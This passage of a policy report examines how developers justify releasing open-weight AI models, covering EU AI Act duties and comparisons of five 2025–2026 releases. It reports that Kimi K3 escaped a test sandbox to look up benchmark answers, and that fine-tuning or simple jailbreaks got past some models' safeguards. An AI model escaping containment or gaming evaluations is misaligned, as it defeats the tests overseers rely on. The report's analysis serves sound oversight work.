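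A single event can also weaken several layers. A stripped model with a search engine may find the documents that the developer filtered out and tell the attacker which supplier asks buyers the fewest questions. Tse and colleagues warn of correlated failures when many applications depend on a few open base models, because a flaw in a base model spreads to every application built on it. For instance, if suppliers used the published model to spot suspicious orders, an attacker could test orders on a private copy until one passed.

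The best evidence on combined safeguards comes from a single red team that tries to get past all of them in one attempt, with the modified model, the documents and a plausible budget. If nobody has run such a test, a cautious reviewer can count only the strongest safeguard. In the example, that is filtering, which alone leaves 0.008. The true figure could be that high if the attackers who escape one safeguard also escape the other, so the case passes only with some evidence that they don't.

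### Ranges instead of single figures

The number of groups that will attempt an attack (fifty) and the share of the uplift that filtering removes (60%) are both estimates. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that each of the five factors in the formula lies between half and double its stated value. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the added risk has a 90% chance of lying between roughly 0.0008 and 0.019 successful attacks a year, and about a 40% chance of exceeding the limit of 0.005.

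The average of the possible results is about 0.006, which is also over the limit, even though the middle estimate is 0.004. The average is higher because if the true risk is double the estimate, it is 0.004 higher, but if it is half the estimate, it is only 0.002 lower. Clymer and colleagues set their limit on expected harm, which means the average, so the release fails. The developer would need a middle estimate of about 0.003 to pass.

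Tse and colleagues point out that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, largely because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last, and they want developers to report this uncertainty. Developers can also reduce some of it with better tests, which could narrow the ranges for supplier checks and filtering within weeks, but the number of future attackers will remain a guess. If the result depends mostly on that guess, more testing of the model won't settle whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the developer needs stronger safeguards or a lower estimate of uplift to leave a margin for error.

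### Who reviews the argument

The people who write such an argument usually work for the company that wants to publish the model, so someone else has to check the argument. Inside the company, a safety committee with the power to stop a release can do this. Outside evaluators can repeat the important tests, and government institutes can contribute knowledge of attackers that companies lack. In 2025, however, Özcan and colleagues found that outsiders had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. Governments have mostly demanded transparency and left the technical measures to companies. California, for example, now requires frontier developers to share how they manage risk.

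The European Union goes further for the most capable models. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, although a developer can contest this and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork, but not if their model has systemic risk. They must then test the model (including against attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

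A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties, and developers who choose another must show that it is adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to models with systemic risk. It asks for much the same argument as the worked example. Developers must:

- define measurable risk tiers and justify how they use them to decide what is acceptable;
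- add a safety margin for weak testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers disable;
- match the skill of the relevant attackers when they test what the model can do;
- use safeguards that are robust enough against fine-tuning and jailbreaks, given how they plan to release the model;
- explain why the risk is acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail.

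The Code lists keeping the weights private at first as one possible safeguard. It does not set the acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose that level themselves but have to define it in advance, so they cannot adjust it to suit a particular release. A reviewer can therefore find that a developer met its own limit and still object that the limit is too high.

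Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless an early search finds none or their model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either predate the Code or have gone through the full assessment, the developer must know enough about how it works, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The existing model in the worked example, with its 0.36% chance of success, would be unlikely to qualify, because even with supplier checks it adds 0.008 successes a year compared with having no model, which is over the same limit. A developer could therefore show that its model adds little risk compared with that one and still need an outside evaluation.

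The Code's reporting schedule suits hosted models better than open ones. Developers send their report to the EU's AI Office by the time they release the model, and they don't have to wait for approval to release it. A developer acting in good faith may send the explanation first and the full test results up to 15 business days later. For a hosted model that is a short delay, but with public weights the AI Office might not find a mistake in the tests until thousands of people had downloaded the model. An open-weight developer should send the full report before publication and leave reviewers time to respond.

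The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, unless their abilities and the ways people can use them have stayed the same. Under the Code, the changes that can undermine the argument include further training, new tools and more computing power at run time. Outsiders can supply all three, so an update may still be needed even though the published file never changes.

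Most of these duties stay with the original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model just over the 10²⁵-operation threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 600 times the earlier estimate for retraining Kimi K3 on hazardous biology. A person who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result would use far less computation than that, though other laws may still apply.

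Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra ones for models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its capacity is more doubtful than its powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. If a developer hears nothing from the AI Office, that therefore doesn't mean anybody has checked its argument.

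### If the argument proves wrong after release

A developer may discover after publication that filtering removes only 30% of the uplift. It cannot filter the copies that people already have, but it can change other numbers in the calculation. With the weaker filtering, the release passes again if suppliers stop at least 64% of attempts instead of 50%. The developer could fund better checks, tell suppliers what kinds of orders to expect, and warn the authorities. It should do this privately first, because a public statement that certain documents restore the skill would tell attackers what to collect.

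The best response depends on which premise failed. If a host has made a stripped copy available to everyone, persuading the host to withdraw it would reduce the share of groups that can use the model, though some may have saved copies. If the number of attempts has risen, police work matters more. Tse and colleagues likewise say that when a published model moves into the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. In every case, the developer can also withhold any software that would make the published model more dangerous.

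Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order could switch off a hosted model for European users, but it would not delete published weights from private computers.

The developer also has to notice that something has gone wrong. Under the Code, it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten. A developer without access to users' requests may never learn that its model was involved. The Code's suggestions include watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media, and offering people an anonymous way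 to report problems. These methods will catch careless attackers more often than careful ones, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that the premises still hold.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the argument name one harm, one period and one limit, and did the developer set the limit before it saw the test results?
2. Does the limit apply to total or added risk? If it applies to added risk, what is the baseline, and how much have earlier releases already added?
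3. Has the developer considered every plausible route to the harm, and the most skilled person who might share a stripped copy?
4. Did testers modify the weights and give the model documents, search and other tools?
5. Do the estimated chances of success already include a safeguard that the developer counts again later?
6. Why should the number of attempts stay the same after the release?
7. Has one team tried to get past all the safeguards together? If not, does the release pass when only the strongest one counts?
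8. Is the average result under the limit once every input has a range?
9. Which premise needs the smallest change to make the argument fail, and how good is the evidence for that premise?
10. Who runs each outside control, and will they warn the developer before they change it?
11. What would refute each premise, who is looking for it, and when is the next check?
12. If a premise fails after publication, what will the developer do, and has it already set aside the money and staff?
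13. Which tests did outsiders repeat, and were they free to publish their disagreements?

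## Published release decisions compared

Few real release decisions are as explicit as the worked example, so readers usually have to piece the argument together from an announcement, a model card and any outside testing. Five releases between August 2025 and November 2026 have enough of a public record for this: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Thinking Machines' Inkling, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

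### Developers that tested a modified model

OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss stayed below the company's High threshold even after malicious fine-tuning, and that publishing it would add little to what open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings "contributed to" the decision to release the model, so OpenAI did not present them as the whole case. This release has the fullest published evidence of the five, including scores, METR's review of the method and SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI has not published the criteria for the threshold.

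Thinking Machines made a more modest claim when it published Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026. It argued that the models were unlikely to add material risk to what existing open models already pose, and did not measure them against a fixed danger threshold. The company recognised that a model behind the frontier can still make harm easier if it is simpler to use or adapt than its rivals, so it also considered how Inkling handles images and sound, how easily users can customise it, and how accessible it is.

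The company's own tests of Inkling covered weapons and hacking, requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model. Only FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, the harms that most sufficiency arguments concern.

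Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, and found that the fine-tuned versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking. This was a weaker test than OpenAI's, which also trained gpt-oss on dangerous tasks. A version of Inkling that only stops refusing is closer to what one skilled developer could make with public tools.

In its statement, Thinking Machines gives conclusions without scores. It does not define "material" risk or specify whether the rival models received the same fine-tuning. The company reports no important difference but does not say how large a difference its tests could have detected.

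Thinking Machines acknowledges some of these limits. It calls its post a high-level framework, not a complete release standard, and has yet to decide what evidence should justify more openness or what should pause it. It expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### Kimi K3: a government test before publication

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by the 27th. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model together and published their results on the 23rd, four days before the deadline.

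The main result was that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step 17 is not halfway through the work.

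The same assessment is less comforting in absolute terms. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. CAISI and AISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it and gives it a way in. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, and an attacker with a private copy can try again. But the simulation contained a deliberate path to the goal and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

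A developer could quote the finding that Kimi K3 is "significantly below" the frontier to support a claim about added risk, and a critic could reply by quoting the successful attack. Both would be right, because the first finding compares Kimi K3 with closed models and the second concerns what it can do to a victim.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting exploits or offensive operations, even though the testers used Moonshot's hosted version with unaltered weights. CAISI had found earlier in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed this kind of help. On this evidence, any defence of Kimi K3's release would have to argue that the model lacks a necessary skill or adds little to what attackers already have, rather than that its refusals would stop hackers.

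The joint test could not settle either point. The two institutes did not report testing a fine-tuned version, and Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone and did not assess biology. They set no limit on acceptable risk and made no recommendation about the weights. Moonshot would have had only four days to act on a serious warning.

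Further evidence came from the security company Irregular, which reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable over long hacking sessions than the open models the company had tested before. It recovered from failed approaches and kept track of how far an attack had progressed. This persistence matters for misuse because an attacker who does not have to supervise the model can run many copies at once. In vulnerability research, though, its attempts did not reach a confirmed security impact.

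In August, Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). By then, Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model.

### GLM-5.3: what a two-week delay could have shown

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner took the delay as a sign that risk management for open models in China was maturing. Concordia AI had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is well informed about the company but not independent of it.

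The model's skill at hacking caused the delay. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and its ability to exploit them then grew more than the company intended. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 within the longer of two time limits, and GLM-5.2 completed 39. Both models came from the same base, so the whole increase came from later training.

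Z.ai based its public case for release on defence. It did not claim that the model was incapable of serious harm or would add little to existing risks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes how the company gave selected security partners early access and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai also opened a public ledger of flaws its models had found, which listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The company conceded that it would lose control over how people modify and use the model after publication.

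Two weeks is far too short for those flaws to disappear. At the median patching time of 107 days, only about 9% of organisations would install a patch in two weeks, even if every patch had been ready on the first day. But in that time partners could have tested the model by trying common jailbreaks, removing its refusals, and fine-tuning a copy on attack data to see how far its score rose. The results could have justified publishing the weights, waiting longer or keeping them private.

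*GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, reports that the weights came out on 25 August, three days early. The accompanying model card has capability scores and unusually detailed notes on how Z.ai obtained them, but no results from the safety testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the partners tried, what they found, or whether any finding could have extended the delay.

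Later tests make that omission more important. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques that Z.ai's security partners should have been able to use. Perhaps the partners did not try them, or Z.ai knew about the weakness and accepted it. A short published report would have made clear which.

Z.ai said it had added protections, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. eWeek also reports that Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, but such a restriction cannot hold once the same weights are public.

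GLM-5.3 also has a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. By noze's count on 2 September, the smaller version had 441,348 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the full model. The cyber scores on the GLM-5.3 card are for the full model, so they are not direct evidence about the version with more downloads.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Nathan Lambert replied in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Six weeks without an attributed attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only average rates above 26 attacks a year. Even that assumes investigators would notice each attack and identify the model behind it.

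### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing part of the skill

When Moonshot faced the same problem two months later, it removed training data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the section on hacking in Moonshot's announcement. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as its later training grew. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

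Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro met this standard because it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

Moonshot's evidence came from an internal test called xdev-bench-hard, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*. Each task reproduces a real flaw in software such as the Linux kernel or the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must write an attack that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment and retrieves a hidden string. It has three attempts and no strict limit on time or text.

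| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

The most useful comparison is between the two versions of K3.1 Pro, because they differ mainly in the removed data. Removing it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But further training had raised the score by 57 points since Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain.

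The three-attempt limit may also make the removal look more effective than it would be in practice. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the published model would need only four or five attempts to match what the other version did in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the published model would probably still fail some of them, but an attacker who made one or two more attempts would close part of the gap.

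Removing the security data mattered more than the 9.5-point drop suggests, because it put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model. With all its data, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash and set a new record among the open models in the comparison. Whether the removal protects anyone depends on how closely the test resembles real attacks. Outsiders cannot judge this well because Moonshot published the scores and a description of the test, but not the test itself.

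The filtering also came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in its original training. The filtering excluded only some additional practice. The results of *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter covered all of training, therefore don't apply to this release.

Antipov notes that nobody knew in October how hard it would be to restore the lost skill, and that Moonshot had offered no independent evidence that the reduction would last. Moonshot was well placed to find out, because it had the removed data and knew the target score from a version of the model trained with that data. It could have fine-tuned the public version on the removed data and counted the training steps until the score returned to 90%. If a few hours of training were enough, the removal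 would protect only against people who use the model without further training.

### Decisions to hold back or narrow access

Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of holding a model back. Anthropic does not usually publish weights, but this time it restricted hosted access too. Fasano and colleagues explain that the company expected other models to acquire the same hacking ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. Selected partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is good evidence that restricted access can be productive, although the number of flaws found does not measure how much safer anyone became.

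The head start over open models lasted about four months. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56. Baptista and Chen point out that Z.ai's plan for gradual access echoed Anthropic's. However, Anthropic and OpenAI can keep requiring organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, as they do now, while Z.ai lost control over access to GLM-5.3 once it published the weights.

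Developers can also publish the weights under a licence that restricts their use. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3. The GLM-5.3 licence allows almost anything, but companies that sell access to models and earn more than $10 billion a year together with their affiliates must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

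The licence clause requiring a review could in principle restore some control over hosting, but it applies only to the largest companies, which have the most to lose from careless hosting and usually have security teams already. A small host that specialises in models without refusals does not need a review, and GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence without the clause. The clause would therefore do little to stop a determined attacker, and commercial rivalry may have motivated it as much as safety did.

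Meta's written policy made withholding a model difficult to justify because it had a loophole for catastrophes that don't depend on one particular model. Under a literal reading, GLM-5.3 might have escaped the critical category because closed models were better at building exploits, even though most attackers could not use those models freely. A company that followed such a rule could release its models less openly for other reasons, but the rule would seldom require it to.

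In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. If the final rules cover published weights, Chinese developers may soon be unable to decide on a release based only on their own view of the added risk.

### The decisions by type of claim

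The row for Kimi K3 records what the joint test supports, since governments and not Moonshot produced that evidence.

| Type of claim | Release | Published evidence | Who checked it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even a modified version stays below a danger threshold | gpt-oss | Scores after training for biology and hacking | METR reviewed the method, and SecureBio helped run tests | The criteria for the threshold |
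| The release adds little to existing open models | gpt-oss | Comparison with three open models | METR and SecureBio | The same malicious fine-tuning for the rivals |
| The release adds little to existing open models | Inkling | Conclusions from internal, outside and fine-tuning tests | FAR.AI, for weapons and hacking | Scores, a definition of "material", and training in dangerous skills |
| The model is well behind closed ones | Kimi K3 | Hacking scores for the hosted version | CAISI and AISI ran the tests | A modified version, and tests in biology |
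| The model stays behind closed ones after data removal | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Scores with and without the data | Nobody outside the company by late October | The test itself, and an attempt to restore the skill |
| Defenders can prepare and will benefit | GLM-5.3 | Capability scores and a ledger of flaws | Vetted partners, who published no results | The partners' findings, and a condition for ending the delay |

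Developers rely most on comparisons with other models. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Moonshot all defended a release partly by pointing to existing models that were at least as capable. None of them argued that refusals would keep misuse at an acceptable level after publication, and Thinking Machines said that refusals are not a durable safeguard. Developers usually argue in public that the model isn't unusually dangerous, and cite safeguards as additional support.

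When weights are public, the ability of modified models is the most important thing to test. Only OpenAI trained its model for dangerous skills and published the scores. Thinking Machines removed refusals but did not train for dangerous skills. The published evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 concerns versions that nobody had modified for harm, so it shows only where an attacker would start. Further training could make these models more dangerous. In GLM-5.3's case, later training alone had already more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score. An attacker would have less computing power than Z.ai but would not need to preserve the model's other abilities.

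Developers seldom test the arguments they give for releasing weights. Z.ai and Moonshot both argued that open models help people secure their own software, and there is at least one good example. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American models blocked them from helping. But one example doesn't show how large the benefit is, and neither company estimated how many flaws defenders would fix before attackers used them, or how many more people would attempt an attack.

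The developers also tested for different harms. OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested whether their models could help with biological weapons and hacking. Moonshot's comparison for K3.1 Pro covers only hacking, and the GLM-5.3 card lists no biology test. A model that is unremarkable at hacking may still have learned a lot of virology, so neither the comparison nor the card can support a general claim that the model is safe to publish.

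Standards differ enough that the same model could pass one developer's rule and fail another's. Under Thinking Machines' rule, the decision on GLM-5.3 would depend on how much it added to existing open models. In July, Kimi K3 scored about 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3, a gain that would be hard to call immaterial without evidence that the extra points had no practical use. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress toward an exploit, so that evidence would have to show which steps the new model could complete.

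It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 would pass Moonshot's rule. The result would depend on which test Moonshot chose and how it treated small differences, and its published principle specifies neither. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 stayed well behind the leading closed models, the best of which scored 78.0%. On CyberGym, which tests the discovery of known flaws, it scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison. That is technically a new frontier, but a lead of 0.7 points is within the margin of error for one run of 1,507 tasks.

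Nobody outside OpenAI can apply OpenAI's rule to GLM-5.3. Doing so would require scores for a maliciously fine-tuned version, which Z.ai has not put in its model card, and the criteria for the High threshold, which OpenAI has kept private. OpenAI's rule is the only one of the three whose limit does not change when another company publishes a stronger model.
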